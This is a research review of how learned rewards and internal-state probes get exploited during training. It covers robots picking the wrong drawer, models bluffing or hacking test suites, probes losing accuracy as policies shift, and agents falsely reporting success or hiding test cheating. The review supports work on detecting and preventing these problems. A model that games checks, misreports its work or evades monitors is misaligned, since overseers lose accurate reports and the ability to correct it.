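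| Outcome | Starting rate | Mean score | Score minus overall mean | Estimated change | Measured change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 17.2 | 0.64 | +0.32 | +11.0 | +10.2 |
| Wrong drawer | 14.1 | 0.61 | +0.29 | +8.2 | +10.9 |
| Other failure | 68.7 | 0.18 | −0.14 | −19.2 | −21.1 |

This is a first-order estimate, which ignores how much scores vary within each outcome. Luo and colleagues did a fuller calculation by reweighting each of the starting policy's 512 attempts. It predicted a rise of 7.2 points in wrong-drawer failures, and the measured rise was 10.2 over all eight of their Robometer runs, including three from a later repetition. The prediction was therefore right about the direction and approximate size of the change, but too low. One reason may be that reweighting only changes how often existing behaviour occurs, while real training also produces new behaviour.

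*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) derives the same rule for language models to explain why models trained on human preferences tend to agree with users' false beliefs. On roughly 30 to 40 percent of prompts that contained such a belief, public reward models gave higher average scores to answers that agreed with it than to answers that corrected it. The researchers then generated several answers to each prompt and kept the one with the highest score. As they generated more answers per prompt, agreement became more common on the prompts where the reward model favored it and less common on the others.

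### What an outcome competes with

On the drawer task, a wrong-drawer failure can replace any other kind of attempt, so the overall mean is the right comparison. This isn't true of every task. In Luo and colleagues' second task, the robot had to place a bright red cube on a wooden block, with a slightly different red cube nearby as a decoy. The starting policy chose a cube mostly by its position, and swapping the cubes barely changed which position it took a cube from. A wrong stack therefore mainly replaced a correct one, and the two have to be compared with each other. These are Robometer's average scores:

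| Cube stacked | Taken from first position | Taken from second position |
|---|---|---|
| Target | 0.55 | 0.73 |
| Decoy | 0.52 | 0.67 |

Robometer scored the target higher than the decoy when the position was the same, but position affected the score more than the choice of cube did. With the target in the first position and the decoy in the second, correct stacks scored 0.55 on average and wrong stacks scored 0.67. As the researchers predicted, training with Robometer increased wrong stacks, which rose from 20 to 69 percent of attempts. Training on true success eliminated them.

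With the cubes swapped, correct stacks scored 0.73 on average and wrong ones 0.52. The researchers predicted no increase in wrong stacks, which fell from 18 percent to zero. In a third test, they put the target back in the first position but mixed in attempts with a blue decoy, which Robometer distinguished from the target much better. Because the policy's choice of position carried over between the two kinds of attempt, they predicted that the attempts with the blue decoy would push the policy towards the target in both. Wrong stacks again fell to zero.

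These predictions are impressive, but they depended on choosing the right comparison. In the swapped arrangement, wrong stacks scored 0.52 and the average over all attempts was 0.34, so the drawer task's comparison would have wrongly predicted an increase. Anyone who uses the rule first has to find out how the policy makes its choices.

### Strong optimisation

As $\beta$ gets smaller, the factor $e^{r/\beta}$ gives more weight to the highest scores, so an outcome's share of those scores matters more than its average score. On the second drawer layout, 13 of the 16 highest-scoring attempts, out of about 21,000, were wrong-drawer failures.

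Luo and colleagues used a simplified setting to study stronger optimisation. The policy generates movements by refining random noise, so they could leave its network unchanged and train only a selector that chose among 24 fixed noise patterns. In two runs with one training algorithm, GRPO, the selector settled on the patterns that Robometer scored highest. Out of 64 test attempts per run, successes fell from 12 to 4 in one run and from 10 to 4 in the other, while wrong-drawer failures rose from 8 to 54 and from 14 to 53. With the simulator's reward, the same method reached 54 and 58 successes.

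Here, anyone who measured the success rate would see it fall and could notice the problem. Weaker optimisation isn't a solution, because the success rate then rises and hides the problem. On the second layout, training the full policy with Robometer increased wrong-drawer failures by 0.7 points at the first of four checkpoints and by 3.8 points at the last, while the success rate rose throughout.

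### A check before training

The rule requires only attempts by the starting policy, so it can be used to test a reward model before training begins. The user runs the policy, labels each attempt as a success, a wrong-object failure or another failure, and scores them all with the reward model. If wrong-object failures score higher on average than the attempts they compete with, training will probably make them more common. Luo and colleagues used between 120 and 512 attempts for this test, about a tenth or less of the number needed for one training run.

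The check's prediction was right in all nine studies. The rates are percentages, and the last column is the change under the learned reward minus the change under a true reward, in percentage points.

| Task and reward | Will wrong-object failures increase? | Before | After | Difference from true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drawer, Robometer | Yes | 14 | 25 | +9.2 |
| Drawer, RoboReward | Yes | 14 | 26 | +9.7 |
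| Drawer, Robometer's published recipe | Yes | 14 | 25 | +9.2 |
| Second drawer layout, Robometer | Yes | 17 | 20 | +5.3 |
| Drawer, repaired Robometer | No | 14 | 16 | 0.0 |
| Stacking, decoy in second position | Yes | 20 | 69 | +68.8 |
| Stacking, target in second position | No | 18 | 0 | 0.0 |
| Stacking, two decoy colours | No | 18 | 0 | 0.0 |
| Stacking, repaired Robometer | No | 20 | 0 | 0.0 |

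They made seven of the nine predictions before training, all except the two for Robometer's ordinary reward on the drawer layouts. The record is good, but the nine tests are far from independent, because they cover only two tasks and four of the drawer studies used the same starting policy. The experiments with noise patterns provide broader support and also included another reward model, LIV. Across 26 settings, the predicted and measured changes in wrong-object failures had a rank correlation of 0.89.

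The check also requires choosing which failures to look for and labelling them. A simulator can label them if it tracks the objects, and a person can label them from a few hundred videos. But the check can't reveal a failure that the starting policy never produces. In Liu and colleagues' world model, for example, the robot learned to move in front of a cube because the model simulated that movement badly. Checking the starting policy's attempts would have caught this only if some of them already included the movement.

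### Repairing the reward

If the check predicts a problem, the reward has to change, but two simple changes made things worse. Subtracting each attempt's score under "open the top drawer" from its score under "open the middle drawer" made Robometer worse, because naming the top drawer raised the scores of attempts that had opened the middle one. The other change was to give no reward if any object not named in the instruction moved by more than 1 mm. Training with this rule reduced successes from 88 to 25 out of 512; 85 of the starting policy's 88 successes had moved another drawer by more than that.

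The repair that worked changes the images given to the reward model. After each simulated attempt, Luo and colleagues go back to the eight moments that Robometer scores, reset every object not named in the instruction to its starting position, and render the images again. If the robot opened the upper drawer and the instruction didn't name it, the new images show the robot's arm in the same place but the drawer back in its starting position. Robometer then scores these images under the original instruction.

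On the drawer task, this lowered the average score of wrong-drawer failures from 0.61 to 0.19, below the new overall mean of 0.27, while the average for successes fell only from 0.64 to 0.61. Training then raised success by 14.1 points and wrong-drawer failures by 1.9, almost the same as with the simulator's own reward. In the stacking arrangement where wrong stacks had reached 69 percent, they fell to zero, and success rose from 19 to 82 percent. On the physical robot, wrong-drawer failures occurred in 10.8 percent of trials with the repaired reward and 24.2 percent with ordinary Robometer, at about the same success rate. Rendering the images again without moving the objects back didn't help, so the improvement comes from the reset.

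The repair doesn't need outcome labels, but it needs a simulator that can restore and re-render each scene, so it can't be used to train directly on a real robot. The repair also hides side effects. If Tian and colleagues' robot had knocked the bowl over and the instruction hadn't mentioned the bowl, the new images would show the bowl back in its place, and the reward wouldn't train the policy to avoid the collision.

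If labels are available, a classifier trained on them can supply the reward instead. Luo and colleagues trained a small classifier on 384 labelled drawer attempts, using features from the policy's own camera-processing network. On the second layout, using the classifier's output as the reward raised success by 15.8 points without increasing wrong-drawer failures. By comparison, Robometer raised success by 8.4 points and wrong-drawer failures by 3.8 points. The classifier is close to a probe on the policy's internal state. However, the researchers kept the camera-processing network fixed while training the policy, so the policy could change what the camera saw but not how the network represented it.

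## Does an internal signal stay accurate once training acts on it?

If training had also updated the network that supplied input to Luo and colleagues' classifier, it could have changed the classifier's scores as well as the robot's behaviour.

An outside judge such as Robometer gives the same video the same score throughout training, so a policy can raise its score only by acting differently. But a probe on the policy's own hidden states may score the same attempt differently after a training update.

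### Three things that training can change

Suppose a coding agent sometimes submits broken programs, and a probe on its hidden states flags them. Training that penalises flagged attempts can change three things:

- The behaviour. The agent submits fewer broken programs, and the probe still flags the ones it does submit.
- The representation. The hidden states no longer separate broken programs from working ones in the way the probe expects, so the probe misses failures.
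- The link between them. The hidden states still separate the two, but the agent uses the information differently. It might start fixing programs it represents as broken, or start reporting them as finished.

An overseer wants training to improve the model's behaviour and leave its internal representation intact. A change in the link between them is good if it leads the model to repair its failures, but not if it leads to false reports. The overseer can't distinguish these cases from the number of flags alone, and also needs the true failure rate and the trained model's probe scores on a fixed set of old attempts.

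Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, explain why removing the representation can do harm. A model has to recognise a harmful request to refuse it, so penalising every internal sign of harm could damage that recognition.

They also show how a penalty reaches the representation. Let $\tau$ be an attempt by a policy $\pi_\theta$ with weights $\theta$, and let $z$ be the probe's failure score for it, which training tries to lower. With one score per attempt, the gradient of the average score is

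$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}[z] = \mathbb{E}\big[z\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(\tau)\big] + \mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\theta z\big].$$

Following the first term makes high-scoring attempts less likely, while following the second lowers an attempt's score without changing the attempt. Ordinary reinforcement learning treats the score as a fixed number, so it omits the second term. When Fel and colleagues included it in an experiment on reward hacking, training suppressed the hacking but badly degraded the original probe, although a new linear probe could still detect the concept. Without the second term, the original probe stayed largely reliable in their runs, but this isn't guaranteed because the hidden states still change whenever the weights do.

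### A model that represents the truth and reports something else

Training can break the link even without a probe. In *Honesty Is a Race*, Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter language model to say whether a goal followed from given facts and rules. They gave a reward of $b$ for answering yes without a valid proof, and $r$ for answering no if a checker accepted the supporting work. If that work passes with probability $p$, an honest no receives $pr$ on average, so bluffing has a higher average reward when $b$ is larger than $pr$. In many runs with such rewards, the model ended up answering yes to at least 80 percent of the questions whose right answer was no.

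The researchers had fitted a linear probe before this training and left it unchanged. In ten models that had collapsed into bluffing, the probe still ranked true yes cases above true no cases, with an AUROC of 0.92 to 0.99. But the no cases now scored higher than before, so at its original cutoff the probe labeled 55 to 98 percent of them yes, as the models did. An overseer who kept that cutoff would have missed most of the bluffs.

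### What a model learns about a flawed reward

In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026) followed a model's assessments throughout training. They trained a 14-billion-parameter coding model on a proxy reward, the share of tests a program passed in an incomplete suite with three known loopholes. A complete test suite gave the true score. They counted a program as a hack if it scored at least 80 percent on the proxy and under 10 percent on the complete tests. Hacks eventually made up about 65 percent of the model's programs.

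The paper uses PRIME, a name taken from its title, for three abilities: assessing whether a program really solves the task, predicting whether the proxy will accept it, and explaining how to exploit the gap between the two. At each checkpoint, the model answered questions about the same set of honest solutions, partial solutions, hacks and ordinary failures, without seeing any test results.

Fixed candidate programs matter because the model's own programs change during training. If the researchers had probed the model on its latest programs, a rising score might only have meant that it was writing more hacks. When the programs stay the same, any change in the score must come from a change in the model.

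Two other language models rated each answer from 0 to 5. The researchers recorded the hidden state just before each answer began. For each ability, they took the average state before highly rated answers at step 200 and subtracted the average state before poorly rated ones. They then used the resulting direction as a probe at every checkpoint. The table gives the training step at which each ability emerged.

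| Ability | In hidden states | In answers |
|---|---|---|
| Assessing correctness | 22 | 27 |
| Predicting the proxy reward | 43 | 47 |
| Explaining an exploit | 96 | 103 |

All three abilities appeared before sustained hacking began at about step 164, when hacks first made up a quarter of the model's programs in two evaluations in a row.

The raters scored how clearly the model assessed a program, and a clear but wrong assessment could score well, so the first row doesn't mean that the model could recognise a hack by step 27. The probes learned from these ratings and have the same limitation. At step 40, the model's reasoning treated 82 percent of the fixed hacks as correct solutions and acknowledged only 11 percent as wrong. The share it acknowledged rose to 34 percent by step 80 and 74 percent by step 200. The model was therefore willing to judge programs well before it judged hacks accurately.

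At about step 180, the researchers switched copies of the model to other rewards. Under the true reward, hacks fell from 40 to 6 percent of programs within 20 steps, and later to 3 percent. But the model still showed all three abilities on about 73 percent of the fixed set of hacks, almost the same as before. A low hack rate is therefore poor evidence that a model can no longer hack. After 80 steps, the researchers restored the flawed reward, and hacking passed 25 percent again within 22 steps. This quick return doesn't show that the three abilities drive hacking, because the model may have kept the habit of writing hacks.

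Removing the three PRIME directions from the hidden states is a more direct test. It lowered the hack rate by 26 percentage points, while coding accuracy on a test with no evaluator to exploit fell only from 61 to 59 percent. Removing a direction associated with coding success cut that accuracy to 44 percent. But removing the PRIME directions also reduced partial solutions that passed the proxy and increased ordinary failures, so Beigi and colleagues treat the result as evidence of a causal role, not as a fix without side effects. Because the test removed all three directions together, it doesn't show that the model uses its assessment of correctness in particular.

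### When a monitor's verdict changes the reward

In PRIME, no reward depended on the probes. Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, studied the harder case, in which a probe reads the policy's current hidden states and its verdict affects training. They trained Qwen3-4B, a small language model, in three environments with loopholes:

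- In coding, a program could bypass the real tests and still earn the full reward.
- In medical chat, half of the patients suggested a wrong diagnosis. A wrong answer that agreed with the patient earned half as much as a right one.
- In biography writing, the reward gave double weight to the number of facts, which made it profitable to invent them.

The researchers identified true hacks separately, using the real tests, a physician's answer or a Wikipedia article, depending on the environment. They compared probes trained on other datasets, such as examples of deception, with a large language model that judged the text. They also simulated monitors that knew the true labels but made random mistakes. When a monitor flagged an attempt, the researchers either penalized it or screened it, which means dropping it from the comparison that determines the policy's update.

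On the coding task, most runs still ended in hacking despite penalties from the ordinary probe and judge. Simulated monitors with 70 or 90 percent accuracy suppressed hacking at least as well as these real monitors, which had been equally or more accurate before training. A policy can learn to exploit a monitor's consistent mistakes but not random ones.

The size of the penalty explains part of the failure. A hack earned 3.5 points and lost 3 if the monitor caught it. If a monitor caught 90 percent of hacks, a hack would earn 0.8 points on average, compared with about 1.25 for an honest attempt. But the ordinary probe caught only 51 percent of hacks in a separate test. At that rate, a hack would earn about 2.0 points on average and an honest attempt about 1.3, so hacking would have earned more points even if the probe's accuracy had never changed.

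Models trained against an activation monitor have also sometimes learned to evade it. Wong and colleagues checked for this by scoring the same text twice, once with the trained model's hidden states and once with the original model's. The ordinary probe's score was 0.24 lower with the trained model's hidden states, on a scale from 0 to 1.

A probe trained on hacks from three earlier runs in the same environment suppressed hacking both when the researchers repeated those runs with the probe in place and in seven new runs. Its scores on fixed text didn't shift in the repeated runs but fell by 0.32 in the new ones. An overseer who looked only at the hack rate wouldn't have noticed that the probe was becoming less reliable in the new runs.

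These shifts happened under ordinary penalties, without the second term in the equation above. They are hard to reconcile with Fel and colleagues' finding that the original probe stays largely reliable under such penalties. Differences in how much the models hacked can't fully explain the discrepancy. With the ordinary probe, the shift came after hacking had become common, whereas Fel and colleagues' training suppressed hacking, but the seven new runs shifted even though the probe was suppressing hacking.

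Screening prevented the shift completely, although some screened runs still learned hacks that the probe had never been able to detect. Screening didn't help with judges. Heavier penalties suppressed hacking better but were associated with larger shifts. In the most extreme setup, 40 percent of runs ended up producing almost only wrong answers.

For the other two environments, the researchers lowered the monitors' thresholds and replaced some hard training problems with easier ones. They also used the probes for screening and a more capable model as the judge. The table gives the change in true hacking, in percentage points, compared with training without a monitor.

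| Environment and monitor | Ordinary penalty | Improved design |
|---|---|---|
| Medical chat, probe | No reduction | −22.4 |
| Medical chat, judge | Some reduction | −23.2 |
| Biographies, probe | No reduction | −9 |
| Biographies, judge | No reduction | −86.2 |

In medical chat, both improved designs reduced hacking to the level of training without the loophole, and performance fell by about one point at most. The probe was enough for this despite an AUROC of only 0.65. In a test at its lowered threshold, it flagged 75 percent of hacks and 48 percent of other answers. Screening can work with that many false alarms because discarding a good answer wastes computation but doesn't train the policy to avoid such answers.

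The biography probe did much worse. It caught 68 percent of the hacks in its test data but only about 30 percent of those that emerged during training.

Easier problems reduced hacking even without a monitor. On the coding task, all unmonitored runs with hard problems ended in hacking, compared with 60 percent of those with easy problems. An honest attempt earns more reward when the model can often solve the problem. These results come from one small model and loopholes the researchers already knew about, so a monitor for unknown hacks would probably do worse.

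### Comparing the safeguards

One way to protect a reward probe is to have it read a frozen copy of the model, as Prasad and colleagues did. *Breaking the Solver Bottleneck* (2026) does the same for a model that writes training problems, and *Drop the Act* (2026) does so for one that learns to avoid performative reasoning (steps written only for show). The frozen copy is then effectively an external evaluator, so shifts in the policy's own hidden states don't affect the reward. However, the policy can still learn to produce text that the probe scores wrongly. *Drop the Act* measures the remaining performative reasoning with the same probe that guided training, so that measurement can't rule this out.

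Another option is to keep one probe out of training and use it only to check the result. This removes direct training pressure on the probe, but ordinary training can still make it outdated. In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) tested fixed safety probes on two models after routine updates. LoRA, a common form of fine-tuning, lowered AUROC by at least 0.05 in 43 percent of cases, compared with about 2 percent for compressing the model's weights. A fall in a held-out probe's accuracy is therefore a reason to investigate, but it doesn't show that the model has learned to escape monitoring.

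A held-out monitor may also share the training monitor's weaknesses. In Wong and colleagues' coding runs, accuracy dropped by 43 percent for the judge used in training and by 30 to 34 percent for three judges kept out of training. Choosing between training runs by their held-out score also favours runs that happen to exploit the held-out monitor's mistakes.

Retraining a probe on fresh labelled runs shows whether the information is still there. Fel and colleagues suggest trying progressively less restricted monitors: the original probe, a new linear probe, a nonlinear one, a probe at another layer, and finally a different model. In one of their image classifiers, the original probe's AUROC fell to 0.44 after they applied a method for erasing a concept from one layer. A new linear probe reached only 0.59, but a nonlinear one scored above 0.98, so the concept was still present in a form that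 linear probes could not detect.

Retraining a probe doesn't always restore its full accuracy. Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026), in *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, followed a model through reinforcement learning on code, using a probe trained to identify which task the prompt had assigned to a given name. The original probe's accuracy fell from 86 to 71 percent, and a retrained probe reached 79 percent. In Duan's experiments, realigning the hidden states without any new labels repaired all 111 outdated probes that needed it. But the training in those experiments didn't target the probes, so the same repair might not work after training that does.

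Retraining the detector also needs examples of failure, which become scarce if the model's training succeeds. The labels have to come from outside the model, such as from complete tests, a simulator or a person. Unlike the other safeguards, these labels measure behaviour directly, so changes in the hidden states don't affect their accuracy. They can be expensive to collect, so an overseer may be able to check only a sample.

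That sample has to include attempts the probe didn't flag. If 1 percent of unflagged attempts are really failures, a random check of 50 has about a 40 percent chance of including at least one, and a check of 300 has about a 95 percent chance. Any missed failures found this way are also the most useful examples for training the next probe, which would otherwise learn only from the kinds of failure the old one already detected.

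## When an agent wrongly reports success, does it represent the failure?

A false success is an agent's report that a task is complete when it is not. Such reports are common. An internal success detector could help an overseer catch them if the agent's hidden states encode the failure. Researchers have found signals that predict some false reports, but no published study appears to show whether an agent that wrongly writes "done" usually represents the task as unfinished.

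### How often agents report success falsely

How often agents wrongly report success depends heavily on the setting and on what the researchers count. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) compared agents' claims with the final state of a database on two benchmarks, AppWorld, which simulates personal apps such as email and payments, and tau2-bench, which simulates customer service. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) had twelve models review sets of files and checked the tool records to see which files the models had opened. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) sampled reports from real conversations between developers and coding agents. *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions* (Yin, Guan and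 colleagues, 2026) ran six browser agents on websites with added complications such as decoys and network errors. *AgentDecept* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) put nine models under pressure in simulated apps, for example with a notice that threatened the agent's future use.

| Study | What counts | Share | Out of |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advani, AppWorld | Agent records "success" | 75.8% | 1,879 failed runs with an explicit verdict |
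| Advani, tau2-bench | Closing message claims a completed action | 35.6% | 1,730 failed runs |
| Smyth and colleagues | Agent claims a full review or doesn't mention the gap | 80.4% | 774 incomplete reviews |
| Yang and colleagues | Report has at least one false or unsupported claim | 37.2% | 435 reports, whatever the outcome |
| Yin and colleagues | Agent declares the run finished | 75% | Failed runs on altered websites |
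| Zhang and colleagues | Report misleads the user | 0 to 24.8%, by model | All runs with a clear verdict |

The AppWorld figure leaves out 3,120 runs in which the agent recorded no verdict, and two agent designs that recorded "success" whenever they finished, whatever the outcome. The models, which include GPT-4o, are now old. On tau2-bench, agents completed most tasks, so the 616 false successes were only 6 percent of the 9,876 runs. In the file reviews, 55 percent of all runs ended in a misleading report, because two thirds of the reviews were incomplete.

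That last result is striking because Smyth and colleagues gave an agent credit for a file if it saw just one line unique to that file, and all the files fit within the model's context window. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review also missed planted defects about 1.8 times as often as agents that had opened every file.

A model can do well on one of these tests and badly on another. Claude Opus 5 produced no misleading reports in 472 judged AgentDecept runs, but it falsely claimed that 36 of its 61 incomplete file reviews were complete. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026) reports that, in two tests, the two newer models failed to mention obstacles such as a missing file more often than GPT-6 Astra did. Extra instructions in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, substantially reduced these omissions.

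Some labels may overcount false reports of success. In a pilot for *Truthgate* (2026), a small coding agent worked on tasks with contradictory tests. A label based only on the agent's actions counted nine false reports of completion, but in all nine the agent had openly said that it edited the contradictory test, and it never hid a failure in 36 runs. A benchmark's score can also be wrong, so Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues (2026), in *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation*, reran the grader before counting a claim as false. They note that even this check can't show whether the agent knew its report was false.

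### Why model judges miss them

Advani asked five language models to judge whether agents had completed tau2-bench tasks, using five prompts. No combination of model and prompt had an AUROC above 0.65, even when the judge also received the full task specification. The judges gave completion scores 0.27 to 0.36 higher to runs with confident phrases such as "successfully", regardless of the real outcome.

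Confident closing messages can't be the whole explanation, though. Judges still scored no higher than 0.65 when the prompt left out the closing message, or when it left out everything the agent had written. On AppWorld, where agents write no closing message, the best judge reached only 0.54. There the judges gave credit for long sequences of actions, even though an agent can read a lot of data without changing anything.

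The transcripts did contain useful evidence. A simple classifier based on word frequencies reached 0.83 on new tau2-bench tasks, though it had the advantage of training on labelled runs. Newer judges may also do much better. Yang and colleagues asked GPT-6 Astra to find unfaithful claims in 419 coding reports, given the records of the work behind them. Its average F1 over faithful and unfaithful reports was about 80 percent, and rose to 93 percent when the researchers told it which kinds of discrepancy to check. The task was to find false claims about coding work, so the results aren't directly comparable with Advani's.

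### Three explanations for a false report

An agent might report success falsely for at least three reasons:

- Misjudgement. The agent's internal state represents the task as complete, and the report matches it.
- Misreporting. The internal state represents the failure, but the agent reports success anyway.
- Default ending. The agent writes "done" because that is how it usually ends a run, and the outcome has little influence on the report.

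Some false reports are almost certainly misjudgements. In 504 of Yin and colleagues' runs, the website returned an apparently successful response without saving the change, and 70 percent of these runs failed. An agent that doesn't check the saved data has no evidence of the failure for its hidden states to represent. Yang and colleagues describe a coding agent that said it had fixed a database when its code had discarded every command meant to create the tables. The agent found the mistake only after the user reported the same errors again.

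*Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) reports that software agents' written reasoning overlooked their errors in 76 percent of cases. This is also consistent with the agents misjudging their work, but their hidden states could still represent errors that the written reasoning leaves out.

The best behavioural evidence for misreporting comes from paired tests. *DECEPEVAL* (Xu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) gave nine models tasks that explicitly stated the relevant facts, including any tool failure. Each task had a neutral version and one that added an inducement to misreport, such as a penalty for missing a deadline. On tool-use tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol misrepresented the situation in 2 percent of neutral runs and 37 percent of induced ones. Across the nine models, the rates ranged from 2 to 24 percent in neutral runs and from 27 to 81 percent in induced ones. The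 models usually reported the facts correctly without the inducement, so the increase is unlikely to be due to a failure to understand them.

Written reasoning sometimes shows the mismatch directly. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) examined 467 episodes in which coding agents cheated on tests that conflicted with the specification. In 454 of them (97 percent), the agent recognised the conflict in its reasoning. GPT-5.6 Sol considered a trick to make a temperature converter pass a faulty test and added that it "feels like cheating". In its report, it described the wrong value as the test suite's "calibration expectation". All of these episodes involved cheating, so the 97 percent figure doesn't measure how often agents recognise ordinary failures before reporting success. Models also varied widely in how openly they told users about the conflict.

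The two AppWorld designs that always recorded "success" are the clearest example of a default ending. *AgentSWE* (2026), which tests whether coding agents can build other agents, found a similar bias toward reporting success. The records contradicted nine final reports, all of which claimed completion, and none of the 21 that admitted partial completion or failure. Unbiased mistakes would probably include some reports of failure after a success. But agents that judged their work too optimistically or misreported it deliberately would show the same bias as agents that reported success by default.

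Training may also lead agents to report success by default, even if they have no aim to deceive. *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* (2025) suggests that agents often treat a tool error as a minor glitch and carry on as if the tool had worked, because training favours fluent, complete-looking answers.

Advani found that false successes made up 45 percent of failures in tau2-bench's airline tasks and 47 percent in its retail tasks, but only 3 percent in its telecom tasks, where the simulated user can check the result. This difference fits all three explanations, because the user's check might correct the agent's judgement, discourage a false report, or keep the conversation going past the point where the agent would normally write "done".

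### Agents that stop too early or too late

Most of these studies look only at agents that have failed. *Done, But Not Sure* (Chen, Fang and colleagues, 2026) also looks at agents that succeed but don't report it. It tests 20 models on 1,000 episodes in simulated houses. The agent sees a first-person image at each step but isn't told whether its actions worked. It has to end with a report, such as "success" or "off", which a program compares with the actual state of the house.

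The researchers give two scores. World completion is the share of episodes that end with the house in the required state. Benchmark success also requires a correct report from the agent.

| Model | World completion | Benchmark success |
|---|---|---|
| Doubao-Seed-1.8 | 40.4% | 37.1% |
| InternVL3.5-38B | 39.9% | 17.4% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 39.2% | 18.9% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B, with reasoning | 30.7% | 26.4% |

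The first two models completed almost the same share of tasks, but InternVL3.5-38B often continued until it ran out of steps. On the simplest task, clicking on a visible object, it reached the goal in 79 percent of episodes but got credit in only 16 percent. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4 more often ended by falsely reporting success. The gap between the two scores mostly does not capture these false reports, because an agent that reports success without completing the task fails on both.

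These results count against the idea that every agent defaults to "done". The researchers acknowledge that the results don't identify what went wrong inside the agents. An agent that keeps moving after turning on a lamp may not have registered that the lamp is on, or it may have registered this but not reported it. An agent that reports success too early may have misread the image or simply stopped.

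Giving agents feedback on their actions raised world completion broadly but improved reporting in only some models. For the others, lack of information about whether an action had worked was probably not the main reason for bad reports.

### An experiment that could separate the explanations

To test this directly, researchers would need to run an agent many times on each task, record its reports, and establish the true outcomes with checks it can't see. They would also need to read a probe at the last token before each report begins, then copy the run at that point and ask the copy whether the task succeeded, with nothing at stake in the answer.

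The key comparison is between false and true successes on the same task. In both, the agent is about to write "done", so a probe that only detects the coming words can't tell them apart. The within-task comparison also prevents the probe from relying on task difficulty. For runs that failed but ended in a report of success, the explanations predict different results:

| Explanation | Probe reading | Separate answer |
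|---|---|---|
| Misjudgement | Success | Success |
| Misreporting | Failure | Failure, or a repeat of the false report |
| Default ending, failure registered | Failure | Failure |
| Default ending, outcome not registered | No consistent reading | Depends on what the model finds when asked |

The order of the readings matters because the question itself may lead the model to re-examine its work, which is how the database agent discovered its mistake. A correct answer to a later question therefore doesn't show that the agent had registered the failure when it wrote the report.

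A detector can also give the same reading whether an agent is misreporting to get credit for the task or writing "done" only to end the run. To tell these cases apart, researchers could let the agent end a run without saying whether it succeeded. An agent that writes "done" only to stop would then have less reason to claim success, but one seeking credit would still have a reason.

A probe makes mistakes, so its reading can't settle individual cases, but it could help estimate how common each explanation is. Suppose a probe flags 80 percent of failures that agents admit, 10 percent of true successes and 45 percent of false successes. If registered failures look like admitted ones to the probe, and all other false successes look like true successes, the share $x$ of false successes with a registered failure satisfies

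$$0.8x + 0.1(1-x) = 0.45,$$

which gives $x = 0.5$. In this invented example, the agent registered the failure in half of its false successes. The estimate would be wrong if the probe had partly learned to detect that an agent is about to admit a failure.

### What the closest studies found

No published study appears to have made this four-way comparison for completion claims. The closest is *Before Agent Tells The Lie* by Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), who gave Qwen3-14B tasks with an obstacle, such as a broken tool or a missing file. They collected 2,000 runs, half with honest reports and half with deceptive behaviour such as fabricating a file. Their detector compared a run's hidden states with those from earlier honest and deceptive runs, using only the steps before the agent's behaviour revealed which kind of run it was. Its AUROC on 500 test runs was 0.894, or 0.904 without the last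 seven of those steps.

Every task had an obstacle, so the detector learned to separate honest reports from false ones, not failure from success. It could be detecting that the agent has registered the problem and is about to hide it. If the agent registers the problem only in the honest runs, the detector could equally be picking up that it hasn't registered the problem. The researchers also don't report comparing honest and deceptive runs of the same task, so some of the signal may reflect which tasks tend to produce deception.

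Li and colleagues then changed the hidden states in runs the detector flagged, adding the average difference between honest and deceptive runs at every layer. Of the 216 flagged runs that would have been deceptive, 121 became honest, but 13 of the 48 that would have been honest became deceptive. The change clearly affects reporting. The researchers would need to try it on tasks the agent had completed to find out whether it makes reports more accurate or just makes the agent more likely to admit failure.

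Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, studied agents that stop before the task is done, raise no error and answer fluently. Detectors based on the agents' internal states identified failed runs better than transcript length or text similarity did. The result suggests that internal states carry some information about these silent failures, but doesn't rule out that the detectors were picking up task difficulty.

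Zhang and colleagues' probe for false claims read the hidden states of GLM-4.7-Flash while that model processed transcripts written by Gemini. The probe had an AUROC of 0.979 on AgentDecept, but it caught only 7 of 37 runs with false claims at a threshold that flagged 1 percent of ordinary turns. The result shows that an observer model can register signs of a false claim in the text, but it doesn't show what Gemini represented when it made the claim.

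Deception probes have done well in a test similar to telling true reports of "done" from false ones. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) trained probes to detect statements a model believes to be false. In the test, two models gave the same denial of a hidden goal, which was true for one model and a lie for the other. The probe separated the true denials from the lies with an AUROC of 0.995. However, the lying model had been trained to have the hidden goal, whereas an agent may never register that its task has failed.

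Hollinsworth and colleagues' definition of belief also makes their method hard to apply to this question. They count a model as believing something if there is clear evidence for it in the context, such as a tool result. By that definition, an agent that overlooks an error message and reports success is knowingly stating a falsehood, so the label covers both misjudgement and misreporting. In *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026), probes could identify which instructions a model was following even when the response made no claim that could be a lie, so a high AUROC alone doesn't show that a probe detects lying.

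Hollinsworth and colleagues also ask the model "Did you respond truthfully?" and measure how strongly it favours admitting a falsehood, which can then be compared with the probe's output. *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning* (2026) makes a similar comparison for models judging whether a proposed answer to a planning problem is valid. The probe was right and the model's stated judgement was wrong in 32 percent of samples, and both were wrong in 18 percent.

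The models' stated judgements may have had little connection to the information the probe found. They were right only 50 percent of the time, compared with 66 percent for the probe. If the models had answered by flipping a coin, the probe would have been right and the answer wrong in 33 percent of samples, almost exactly the observed figure. That figure therefore does not show that the models knew the answer and failed to express it, or that they concealed it.

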